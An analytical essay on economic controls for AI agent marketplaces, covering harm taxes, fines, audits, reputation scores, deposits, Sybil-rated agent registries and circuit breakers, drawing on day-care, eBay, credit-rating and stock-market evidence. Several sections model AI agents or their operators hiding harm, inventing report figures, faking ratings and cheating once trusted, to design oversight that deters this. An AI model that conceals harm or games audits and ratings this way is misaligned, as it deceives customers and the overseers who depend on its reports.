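The reporting model treats a fine as only a cost. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe a case where a fine seemed to change what people thought they were allowed to do. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose over the following weeks to almost twice its earlier level, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

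One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine made the teachers' extra time a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and took the small fine as a sign that it would be nothing worse. If so, a larger fine or the threat of losing the child's place might have prevented the increase in lateness.

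Ten centres and one small fine are a narrow basis for a general rule, and a later study of late fees at a video rental store points the other way. In *Size Matters (and So Does Experience)*, Haselhuhn, Pope and colleagues (2012) found that customers who had recently paid a fee returned their next rentals more promptly. The effect was larger for larger fees, though it faded with time. A small fine may backfire when it replaces guilt or the fear of something worse, but fines don't generally encourage what they punish.

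A tax on harm is meant to be treated as a price. If an action does $10 of damage and is worth $15 to a customer, the operator should pay the $10 and go ahead. Faivre and Cen note the objection that firms may treat an AI tax as a fee, or even as a moral licence, and continue as before. They see this as both a weakness and a strength, since an outright ban may be too severe. They worry more about harm that money can't undo, and suggest that putting a price on privacy violations or discrimination may be wrong in principle.

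The fine for hiding harm is meant to deter lying, but operators may treat it as the price of permission to lie. Suppose ten operators face a $20 tax on harm, a $40 fine for hiding it and a 25% audit rate. Six report harm out of a sense of duty, and the other four do whatever costs them least. Hiding harm costs less on average than reporting it at these rates, so the four hide everything and the platform gets six honest reports. If the fine leads the other six to start calculating too, the platform gets none. Operators would be less likely to treat suspension as a price for concealing harm.

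An AI agent instructed to minimise costs has no sense of duty that a fine could replace. It treats the fine as a price from the start, so the reporting model applies to it directly. But agents built on language models learn from human writing, and their developers train them to follow rules, so some may report harm even when hiding it is cheaper. The day-care study can't show whether a fine would weaken that tendency.

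A platform could test this fairly easily. It could give copies of the same agent identical jobs and charges, call the charge a "fee" for some and a "penalty" for others, and then remove it. A copy with no memory of the charge should go back to its earlier behaviour, unlike the parents in Haifa. But the human operators will remember the charge, and they decide what to tell their agents to report.

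### What could an AI tax measure?

The AI tax plans American politicians have proposed don't charge for the harm done by particular agents. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, paid for by technology firms, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to data centres' energy use. These plans are mainly about sharing AI's gains and paying for its side effects, so they require much less information than a tax on harm.

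Faivre and Cen discuss four tax bases, which the table compares with the fee on redundant database entries that Tomašev and colleagues suggest. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| What the tax falls on | Who could measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | Utilities, with meters | What the agents do with them |
| Tokens | The company that sells access to the model | Most training, and models that firms run themselves |
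| Purchases of computing power | The data-centre company | Computing in a firm's own data centres |
| Profits | Tax authorities, from company accounts | Whether the profits came from harmful work |
| Redundant database entries | The platform's software | Harm outside the database |

The first three are relatively easy to check because a second company keeps a record of the sale. If an operator understates its token use, the model provider's bills will show the difference. In the reporting model, this amounts to an audit probability close to 100%, at least for purchases from an outside supplier. The platform's fee avoids the problem because the operator has nothing to report. Invented figures in a supplier report leave no such record, so somebody has to compare them with the supplier's accounts.

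Taxing something easy to measure, such as tokens, can even make audits less effective, because it can make honest work more expensive without charging anything extra for the harm. With one supplier report in fifty audited, the penalty for inventing figures had to exceed $100 to outweigh the $2 of work saved. Suppose doing the work properly takes 50,000 more tokens and the government charges one cent per thousand. Cheating now saves $2.50, so the penalty must exceed $125.

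The revenue could offset this by paying for more audits. For scale, Faivre and Cen note that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for 2026, including up to $10 million for the federal centre that works on AI standards. Fees from tobacco companies already help pay for US tobacco regulation. But unless a law reserves the money from an AI tax for oversight, the government can spend it on something else.

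Tax rates could also depend on audit results. Faivre and Cen consider lower rates for firms whose systems do well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy, but warn that firms might pass the tests while changing little about the risk. A discount for passing would also give firms a reason to look for lenient testers, which is a concern given the pollution readings that clustered just below the limit in Gujarat. Tax authorities would need to choose the testers themselves and have somebody else repeat a random sample of the tests.

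## Do reputation scores replace other oversight or depend on it?

A platform has to pay auditors and testers, but customers rate sellers for free, so the platform might hope to drop some of its other oversight if bad ratings cost sellers enough business. That can work when customers can tell good work from bad and cheats can't cheaply start again under a new name. On the public registries where AI agents now collect ratings, starting again costs very little, and hardly any ratings come with evidence of a real job.

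### When a good record deters cheating

Suppose an agent that writes supplier reports earns $8 a month more than an equally skilled newcomer because of its good record. A newcomer needs ten months to catch up, so the record is worth $80, ignoring interest. The agent could gain $50 by taking payment for a large job and delivering invented figures. If customers are sure to find out, it will have to start again as a newcomer and will end up $30 worse off, so an operator who cares only about profit will keep it honest.

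If customers discover the invention only half the time, the expected loss is $40 and cheating is profitable. If the platform also audits a random 30% of jobs and publishes the results, the chance of discovery rises to 65% and the expected loss to $52, which makes cheating unprofitable. Audits and reputation are complements in this case, because neither would deter cheating without the other.

A good record also increases the temptation to cheat, because customers trust the agent with bigger jobs. If it could gain $100 by cheating on one of those jobs, losing a record worth $80 no longer deters it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses between protecting its reputation and exploiting it by keeping part of the money customers have entrusted to it. Honesty is less likely to be the more profitable choice when the agent can steal more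 or rebuild its record faster. Zhang and colleagues point out that a score alone doesn't limit what the agent can steal, because a buyer who sees a high score may risk any amount. Spending caps like the one in their payment system would keep the gain from cheating below the value of the record.

### Who pays for a buyer guarantee?

Many marketplaces guarantee refunds to cheated buyers. If the platform pays the refunds itself, buyers have less reason to prefer established sellers, and the extra value of the good record falls from $80 to $40. The platform can instead bill the seller for each refund. In the last row of the table, half of the cheated buyers claim a refund.

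| Oversight | Gain the seller keeps | Value of record lost | Net gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | $50 | $80 | −$30 |
| Reputation and a guarantee the platform pays for | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| Reputation and a guarantee billed to the seller | $25 | $40 | −$15 |

Combining a platform-funded guarantee with reputation allows cheating that reputation alone would have prevented. Buyers get their money back, but the platform pays for it. Billing the seller for the refunds instead restores the deterrent.

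With larger stakes, the billed guarantee and reputation can complement each other. If a seller can gain $100 by cheating, the risk of losing a record worth $80 won't deter it. A billed guarantee that recovers 70% of the gain won't deter it alone either, since the seller still keeps $30. The two together deter cheating, because the seller would lose a record worth $40 to keep that $30.

Evidence from eBay fits the case in which sellers pay. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, 2016) studied the effect of adding buyer protection to eBay's badges for sellers with good records. Buyers then paid a smaller premium for the badge, as in the example, but sellers' quality rose and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. The researchers estimate total welfare increased 2.9%. eBay can recover refunds from the seller at fault, which probably explains why the smaller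 premium didn't encourage cheating. The study doesn't supply all four measurements of the pair, because eBay never ran buyer protection without ratings.

In *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) examined almost 1.6 million listings on Eachnet, which dominated online auctions in China in the early 2000s. Dishonest sellers risked bad ratings and, from February 2002, public warnings. Eachnet expelled sellers after three warnings but did not fine them. From October 2001, the site itself refunded buyers up to 3,000 yuan per purchase, which covered nearly everything sold. Eleven months later, it cut the maximum to 1,000 yuan and stopped covering the first 100, so the buyer of a 500-yuan item could recover 400 yuan and the buyer of a 100-yuan item nothing. These differences helped the researchers separate the effect of buyer protection from the site's rapid growth.

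Cai and colleagues estimate that full protection lowered a seller's chance of a positive rating by 4.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 54%. For items above 500 yuan, the fall was 7.9 points. Protection was also associated with higher prices, fewer completed sales and slower growth in the number of listings. Their explanation differs slightly from the example above. They argue that protected buyers will pay more, and that higher prices attract dishonest sellers and increase the gain from cheating.

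The estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, the share of sales with a positive rating rose from 33% to 57% when protection began, while the whole site was changing. The researchers must also assume that protection didn't make satisfied buyers less likely to leave ratings. The contrast with eBay is therefore only suggestive, especially since the two sites differed in much more than who paid for refunds.

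Buyers seem to treat guarantees and reputation as partial substitutes. *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, by Che, Katayama and colleagues, found that a warranty raised the price in eBay car auctions, but by less when the seller had a more established reputation. It found no significant substitution among professional dealers. These prices indicate how much reassurance buyers want, but they don't measure how often sellers cheat.

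### Can reviews replace licences?

The clearest case for letting reputation replace other oversight comes from home repairs. Many US states require a licence for trades such as plumbing and electrical work, and customers can now also read reviews online. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large platform where customers compare bids from tradespeople. The platform took time to verify each licence before displaying it, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after the licence appeared. Displaying the licence made little difference to whom customers hired, while ratings and prices mattered far more.

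Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better ratings or a higher chance that customers would use the platform again. The extra strictness looks redundant for the qualities that customers notice.

But customers may give an electrician five stars for a tidy job with dangerous wiring behind the wall, and no review will mention the wiring until it causes a fire. The study also compares stricter with looser licensing on a platform that always had reviews, so it can't show what licensing achieves without reviews.

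On the agent marketplace, ratings could similarly replace checks on how clearly supplier reports are written, but the figures would still need an auditor.

### Why cheap identities need a deposit or a verified owner

In the first example, the cheating agent loses $80 only because customers treat newcomers worse than established sellers. If they treated both equally well, the agent could take the $50, register under a new name and carry on.

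*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models strangers who meet repeatedly, sometimes make mistakes, and can change their names at will. Cooperation survives if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. The paper proves that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are therefore treated poorly only because dishonest ones could be hiding among them.

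A deposit moves some of that cost to the cheats, because honest agents get their money back. In the earlier case, the platform pays for refunds and a good record is worth only $40 more than a fresh identity. Cheating gains the agent $50, so neither reputation nor a $15 deposit would deter it alone. Together they put $55 at risk, which is enough to deter the agent if the platform always discovers the cheating.

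The deposit must also still be there when the cheating is discovered. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), a provider that asks for its deposit back has to wait at least one more period. If it fails a check in the meantime, software automatically takes a share of the deposit, and the provider can't work again until it has topped the deposit up. Automatic penalties remove the suspicion that an enforcer will be lenient, but their accuracy depends on the check that triggers them.

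Gatta and colleagues note that a larger deposit makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive, and it can change how much effort an honest agent puts into quality. In *AgentCity*, a design for an economy of agents with different owners, Ruan and Zhang (2026) calculate that an agent would need to lock up about $376,000 to take on a high-risk job worth $100,000. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that costs roughly $103 a day, which only well-funded operators could afford. Friedman and Resnick raised the same objection to entry fees, which let customers trust newcomers but keep out those who expect to earn little.

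Verifying who owns each agent avoids much of this cost. Suppose a fresh identity would bring its owner $60 in future profits and an established one $140. Cheating would cost the owner $80 if the agent could return under a new name, but all $140 if the owner were permanently banned. Honest newcomers would then no longer need to pay dues to deter cheating. Eachnet checked each trader's government identity card for a similar reason.

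For AI agents, somebody would have to issue and check these identities. Reid and colleagues write that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly to deal with this, which works badly for agents that run for months. To preserve some privacy, Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each person a single free pseudonym that hides their name but that they can't replace.

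### What the ratings on agent registries are worth

Besides starting again under a new identity, a cheat can register extra identities and have them praise the new one, which is known as a Sybil attack. If a seller can buy a good record this way for a cent, it can replace a lost record for a cent too, so the threat of losing its record deters almost no cheating.

This is roughly the situation on ERC-8004, a set of public registers of AI agents on blockchains. Its software stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but they can submit a rating from another account. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first money, flagged groups that shared a source, and removed their ratings.

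| Network | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

The largest groups of accounts with a shared source of money also rated long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The shared source alone doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same place.

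The ratings would be weak evidence even if nobody had flagged them. On each of the three networks, at least 98.7% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had paid but left out the proof, and found that only 6.2% had ever sent a payment of the relevant kind.

The scores are also easy to change. One extra rating of 100 would lift the typical rated agent to an average of 90. The registers accept almost any number, so a single extreme rating can ruin a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The standard's designers warn against using raw averages and expect buyers to choose whose ratings to count, but the systems that would help buyers judge the reviewers don't exist yet.

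So far, little money depends on these scores. On Base, the typical agent had received only 70 cents in payments the researchers could attribute to it. That is still 259 times the cost of the one rating needed to move its score. The study doesn't establish whether any buyer lost money because of a false rating.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, limiting the influence of any single source of reviewers' funds, and accepting only ratings backed by a payment or a verified task. A payment requirement offers limited protection because an operator can pay itself through a second account. A transaction tax would make this expensive. At 5%, faking 20 sales of $100 would cost $100, more than the good record in the first example is worth. Honest sellers would pay the tax too, but it would protect the value of their ratings.

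Operators can also buy a record outright. ERC-8004 represents each agent as a token that its owner can sell. A sale clears the agent's payment address but not its ratings, which belong to the agent's number rather than its owner. In AgentCity, by contrast, agents earn reputation from verified work and can't buy, trade or transfer it, and each agent's record leads back to a human owner who bears the penalties. This would stop a cheat from buying a trusted identity, though somebody could still buy the company that owns the agent. Ruan and Zhang leave the results of testing AgentCity to a companion paper.

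### Do agents praise one another too much?

One of the two ways Reid and colleagues say reputation systems for agents can fail is that one person can easily create many identities. They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Owning many agents isn't fraud in itself, but a system that counts each agent as an independent voice would give the average owner there about 88 votes.

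The other is gossip that gives praise too much weight relative to criticism. Reid and colleagues base this on an experiment in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 20 agents built on the small language model GPT-4o mini faced three situations where selfishness brings short-term gains. With the reputation system, agents formed opinions of one another, shared them and used them to choose partners.

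| Share of cooperative choices at the end | Full system | No gossip | No reputation or gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 93% | 90% | 9% |
| Joining an energy-saving programme | 85% | 81% | 19% |
| Investing and sharing the proceeds | 98% | 96% | 17% |

Reputation made a very large difference, but these agents couldn't return under new names. Gossip added only a few percentage points beyond the effect of agents' direct experience with one another. These results are less reassuring for a large marketplace, where buyers often meet sellers for the first time and have to rely on what others report.

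In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip and see it as a preference for sharing good news. But some of the praise may have been accurate, since 85% of the agents were joining the programme by the end. A better test would examine what agents say about partners known to have cheated.

Human raters can also withhold criticism. On eBay, sellers used to answer a bad rating with one of their own, which discouraged buyers from complaining. In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the marketplace's overall quality then improved. Eachnet dealt with retaliation by publishing both sides' ratings at the same time, a month after the sale.

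Delayed publication won't help if language models praise others out of habit rather than to avoid retaliation. Reid and colleagues therefore want platforms to reward negative reports and keep their reputation systems open to audit. The two measures should be used together because rewarding criticism would also give sellers a reason to invent complaints about competitors. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no working reputation system that solved the problems of both easily created identities and excessive praise.

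### When a private score gains legal force

Once other oversight relies on a score, its producers may have less reason to make it accurate. Credit ratings are the best-studied example. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade, much as the factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors. Agencies argue that their reputation keeps them honest, because investors would ignore a careless rater.

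Regulators weakened that discipline by giving ratings legal consequences. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, banks could base risk weights on credit ratings. The weight was 20% for a loan to a company rated AA− or better and 100% for a loan to one rated BBB. With a capital requirement of 8%, a bank therefore needed $1.60 of capital to lend $100 to the higher-rated company and $8 to lend the same amount to the other, whether or not the ratings were right.

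Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model what this does to an agency's incentives. A simplified example shows the mechanism. Suppose half of all bonds are good, and it costs the agency $2 to check one. Borrowers pay $10 for a top rating backed by a check, plus *L* dollars for its legal advantage. An agency that checks every bond and gives only the good ones a top rating earns, on average:

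0.5 × (10 + *L*) − 2 = 3 + 0.5*L*

If a rating agency gives every bond a top rating without checking, investors learn nothing, but borrowers still pay *L* for the legal advantage. When *L* is $4, the agency earns $5 if it checks and $4 if it doesn't. When *L* is $8, it earns $7 if it checks and $8 if it doesn't, so it stops checking.

A rating can become considerably more valuable when regulations recognize it. In 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a fourth rating agency, DBRS, whose ratings then counted under investment rules. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that a company's borrowing costs then fell by 0.39 percentage points for each step by which its DBRS rating was better than its ratings from rival agencies. Investors could already see the DBRS ratings, so the new legal status probably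 caused most of the drop.

Using a rating in law doesn't always make it less accurate. In the model by Opp and colleagues, a modest legal advantage for highly rated borrowers can make ratings more or less informative, depending partly on the mix of borrowers and the complexity of what they sell. Checking borrowers becomes unprofitable for the rating agency only when the advantage is large.

Attempts to undo the legal role of credit ratings have also had mixed results. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies then issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades gave investors less information. The act also made it easier to sue the agencies, which may have made them too cautious, so these findings don't isolate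 the effect of removing ratings from the rules.

The measure that replaces a rating also matters. In 2009, US insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities and instead used estimates of expected losses, with no buffer for unexpected losses. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry*, found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets.

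A platform for AI agents could make the same mistake by exempting agents with scores above 90 from audits. The exemption would give operators more reason to fake a high score, and it would remove the audits most likely to catch them. It would be safer to audit low-scoring agents more often and still audit a random share of the rest. Operators might then buy bad ratings for their rivals, but the audit would at least check whether those ratings were deserved.

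## What happens when circuit breakers are added to other controls?

Audits and ratings can take days to affect an agent, so a circuit breaker, which acts within a second, can serve as a backstop. Stock exchanges have used trading halts alongside other controls since the 1980s, with mixed results. Traders who expect a halt may rush to act before it, and halts that follow different rules can interfere with one another.

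### What a halt is for

On Black Monday, 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by more than 20%. US exchanges responded in 1988 with a rule that stops all trading after a large fall. The pause gives buyers time to arrive before frightened sellers accept any price. Under the current rule, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

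At 2:36 pm on 27 October 1997, the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. The halt did little to calm traders. Prices fell rapidly once trading resumed, and at 3:30 pm the Dow's loss reached the second threshold of 550 points, which closed the market early. Regulators then widened the thresholds and switched from points to percentages, since a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises.

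### Why traders rush towards a halt

Suppose prices have fallen 5% and trading halts if they fall 7%. An investor who may need cash this afternoon has a reason to sell now, before trading halts. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a model of two groups of investors who disagree about the economy. Optimists borrow to buy extra shares. That is reasonably safe while they can sell at any moment, but they can't sell during a halt, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to pay off their loans before trading halts. Only the pessimists are left to buy their shares, and they will pay no more than they think the shares are worth.

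Suppose, for example, that the index closed at 100 yesterday and trading halts if it falls to 93. After some bad news, optimists value it at 95 and pessimists at 93, and optimists hold 80% of the wealth. Without a breaker, the price is the average weighted by wealth, 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 93 = 94.6, which is above the halt level. With the breaker, the optimists' selling takes the price down to the pessimists' 93, and trading halts.

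If the pessimists owned half the money, the price without a breaker would be 94, so the breaker would lower it by 1 instead of 1.6. In the 2017 version of the model (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), a breaker therefore adds most to volatility when the pessimists are a small minority. Investors also anticipate the problem and start repaying their loans well before the threshold, which lowers prices throughout the day.

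The breaker still helps in the model by making very large daily swings rarer, although it makes medium-sized ones more common. Whether investors are better off overall depends on why they trade. A halt hurts people who trade to get rid of risks they can't afford, but can help people who would otherwise lose money speculating on mistaken beliefs.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index, from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared the threshold, and that the rise in volatility steepened close to it. This fits the magnet effect, but the market nears the threshold only on very bad days, when frightening news could produce much the same pattern without a breaker.

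The US breaker triggered four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the data showed no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before those halts, so it would probably have kept working without them. He recommends setting thresholds wide relative to normal volatility and looking for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on the price alone.

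### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China's CSI 300 share index fell by 45% between June and August 2015. Individual shares already had daily price limits, usually 10% in either direction and 5% for companies under "special treatment". On 1 January 2016, regulators added a market-wide breaker. A 5% move in the index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end it for the day.

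The breaker reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 1:12 pm | 9:42 am |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 pm | 9:57 am |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 pm | 9:58 am |

On 7 January, the market traded for only about 13 minutes. Regulators suspended the breaker from the next day, after shares had lost more than 10% of their value in four trading days.

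The narrow gap between the thresholds probably contributed. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, whereas the US rule leaves six points between its first two thresholds. The first threshold was also low for such a volatile market, since the index had moved at least 5% from its previous close 33 separate times in 2015. China's exchanges had used prices from that year to test their design. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn against this method because prices from a market without a breaker don't reflect the magnet effect, so halts will be more frequent than the tests suggest.

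The best evidence that the breaker itself made things worse comes from Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They used second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a threshold, price jumps, mostly downward, became more likely. Traders' demand for immediate deals also rose, while the supply of standing offers stayed about the same. In a comparison period without the breaker, which included a move large enough to have triggered it, distance from the threshold had no measurable effect on jumps.

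The price limits on single shares applied in both periods, so the comparison is between those limits alone and the limits plus a breaker. It suggests that the combination was perverse, at least as measured by price jumps. However, neither the direction of prices nor ordinary volatility changed near the threshold, and the breaker triggered on only two days. Jian and colleagues report no major economic news at the time, but a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, which gave other investors another reason to sell first. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that the halts made prices slower to adjust to news and contributed to volatility.

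One analysis of minute-by-minute prices, however, concluded that there was no magnet effect between the two thresholds, because 5% moves in 2015 had no tendency to grow into 7% moves. But China had no market-wide breaker in 2015, so traders had no reason to rush to trade before a halt. If anything, the result makes the January 2016 falls harder to explain without the breaker, because it suggests that ordinary momentum would not have carried the index from one threshold to the other.

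The two kinds of limit may also have strengthened each other's magnet effects. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) examined shares that rose to their 10% ceilings while the market was collapsing. A ceiling has its own magnet effect because buyers hurry to buy before it blocks trades at higher prices. On one measure, this effect was six times as strong when the index came within three percentage points of the market-wide threshold. Buyers then had two reasons to hurry, since either limit could stop them from trading.

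That is direct evidence of an interaction, but it comes from a small group of unusual shares and one of several measures of closeness to the threshold. The shares were also rising, so it can't explain why the market fell. Single-share limits had caused trouble before the breaker existed. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, found that large investors on the Shenzhen exchange tended to buy a share on the day it hit its ceiling and sell it the next day. The more they bought, the further the price later fell back.

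### When exchanges halt separately

Many US exchanges trade the same shares, so a pause on one can send orders to the others. This became a concern during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share and futures prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. About 14% of securities fell much further, and some traded at one cent.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a rule that slowed trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, to give buyers time to arrive. Other exchanges had no such rule. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, considered whether this difference had made that day's crash worse. Sell orders that would have waited on the NYSE may have gone to exchanges with few buyers and driven prices down there. The staff also reported the opposite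 view, that the slowdown had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Their final report, in September 2010, largely rejected the idea that the rule was to blame.

Another pause that afternoon seems to have worked better. At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago exchange that lists S&P 500 futures paused trading in them for five seconds, and their price then rebounded. Sellers couldn't trade the same contract elsewhere during the pause, because no other exchange lists it. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one rebound doesn't prove it.

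US regulators then extended single-share trading halts to every exchange. The current rule, limit up–limit down (LULD), gives each share a price band that moves with its recent price. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, according to the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*.

On 24 August 2015, these common halts ran into rules that exchanges had not coordinated. The NYSE opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 am, five minutes after the start of trading, it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. The official index kept using Friday's closing prices for the rest. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's summary, which contains these lows for the morning:

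| Measure of the S&P 500 | Largest fall from Friday's close |
|---|---|
| Official index | 5.2% |
| Index futures | 7.0% |
| Most heavily traded index fund | 7.8% |
| Value of that fund's shares at live prices | 8.0% |

The market-wide breaker depends on the official index, so it stayed off even though live prices had passed its 7% threshold. The careful opening, itself a safeguard, had disabled the breaker by supplying it with old data, without anyone having decided that it should stay off. This may have been fortunate, because the index fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

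InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 single-security halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, though four fifths of such products had no halt. Exchange-traded products are mostly funds whose price should match the value of the shares they own. When many of those shares aren't trading, nobody can be sure what the fund is worth, so buyers offer less. But delayed openings can't explain all of this, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung widely even though every Nasdaq share opened on time.

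Market participants told the SEC that two rules together had slowed the recovery. The price bands are twice as wide just after the opening as later, so prices could fall in larger steps than they could rise. With bands of 20% and then 10%, for instance, a fund can drop from $50 to $40 within one band but needs three steps to recover, first to $44, then to $48.40 and then to $50. One exchange also limited the price at which a fund could reopen after a halt. Some funds reopened below their fair value and immediately halted again.

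According to the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade body, the exchanges applied halts uniformly but had different rules for reopening. If the exchange where a share was listed hadn't reopened it after ten minutes, the others could resume trading it without waiting. In January 2017, the SEC approved a change that makes every exchange wait until the listing exchange has reopened the share (Federal Register, 2017).

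### Does a transaction tax make halts more likely?

A transaction tax can make a halt more or less likely, because it discourages both the traders whose standing offers to buy absorb a wave of selling and the traders who join the wave. Suppose it takes $10 million of selling to lower a share's price by 1%, and trading halts after a 5% fall. A $45 million wave lowers the price by 4.5% and causes no halt. If a tax drives away a fifth of the standing offers, it takes only $8 million to lower the price by 1%, so the same wave lowers it by 5.6% and trading halts. But if the tax also shrinks the wave by a fifth, to $36 million, the price falls by 4.5% again and trading continues.

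Evidence from real taxes supports the first effect more than the second. France introduced a 0.2% tax on share purchases in large French companies in August 2012. *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) found that trading fell and large orders became harder to absorb. It found no sign that the tax improved the market by driving out harmful traders, although the overall damage was moderate. Sweden doubled its tax in 1986, to a total of 2% for buying and reselling a share. *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (Umlauf, 1993) found that volatility did not fall. Much of the trading in the most popular Swedish shares moved to London. Neither study measured how often trading halted.

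Simulated markets can test taxes and halts under identical conditions. In Jacob Leal and Napoletano's *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (2019), slow traders and very fast ones trade with one another, and their behaviour sometimes produces flash crashes. The researchers tried several policies:

| Policy | Flash crashes | Recovery from a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | Fewer | Slower |
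| Halt after the price has moved too far | No improvement | Slower |
| Halt before a deal that would move it too far | None | Not needed |

Fast traders in this market both cause crashes and help to end them, so a tax that discourages them makes crashes rarer but recovery slower. These results are for single policies, not the tax and the halt together, but they suggest what to expect from the combination. If the early halt removes every flash crash, the tax is redundant for preventing them. With the late halt, the tax might reduce the number of crashes, but both policies slow recovery, so the remaining crashes could last longer than under either policy alone.

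Frank Westerhoff's *The Use of Agent-Based Financial Market Models to Test the Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies* (2008) separately tests transaction taxes and trading halts as ways to stabilise a simulated market where some traders follow price trends and others buy what looks underpriced. An earlier model by Westerhoff and Dieci (2006) has two markets with the same kinds of traders. Taxing one market makes it less volatile but sends speculators to the other, which becomes more volatile, while taxing both makes both less volatile. A tax on only one market would therefore make the other more likely to reach its halt threshold.

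### Halting agents on several platforms

A breaker on the agent marketplace could also have a magnet effect. Suppose 2,000 buying agents each plan to place one order in the next hour, and the marketplace halts for ten minutes if more than 500 orders arrive in a second. A news item makes 400 of the agents order at once, which is below the threshold. If a tenth of the other 1,600 notice the surge and order immediately to get in before a halt, their 160 orders bring the total to 560 and trigger the halt. Agents built on the same language model are especially likely to reach the same conclusion in the same second.

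The marketplace could avoid most of this by accepting 500 orders and making the other 60 wait for a second. An agent has little reason to hurry if it risks losing one second instead of ten minutes. Like the early halt in Jacob Leal and Napoletano's market, this limit acts before the excess deals go through. The breaker that Tomašev and colleagues describe would also avoid a sudden stop, because it starts by raising transaction costs for unusually fast agents. Its fees should rise gradually, though, or agents will rush to trade before each increase. The threshold itself should be chosen using simulations.

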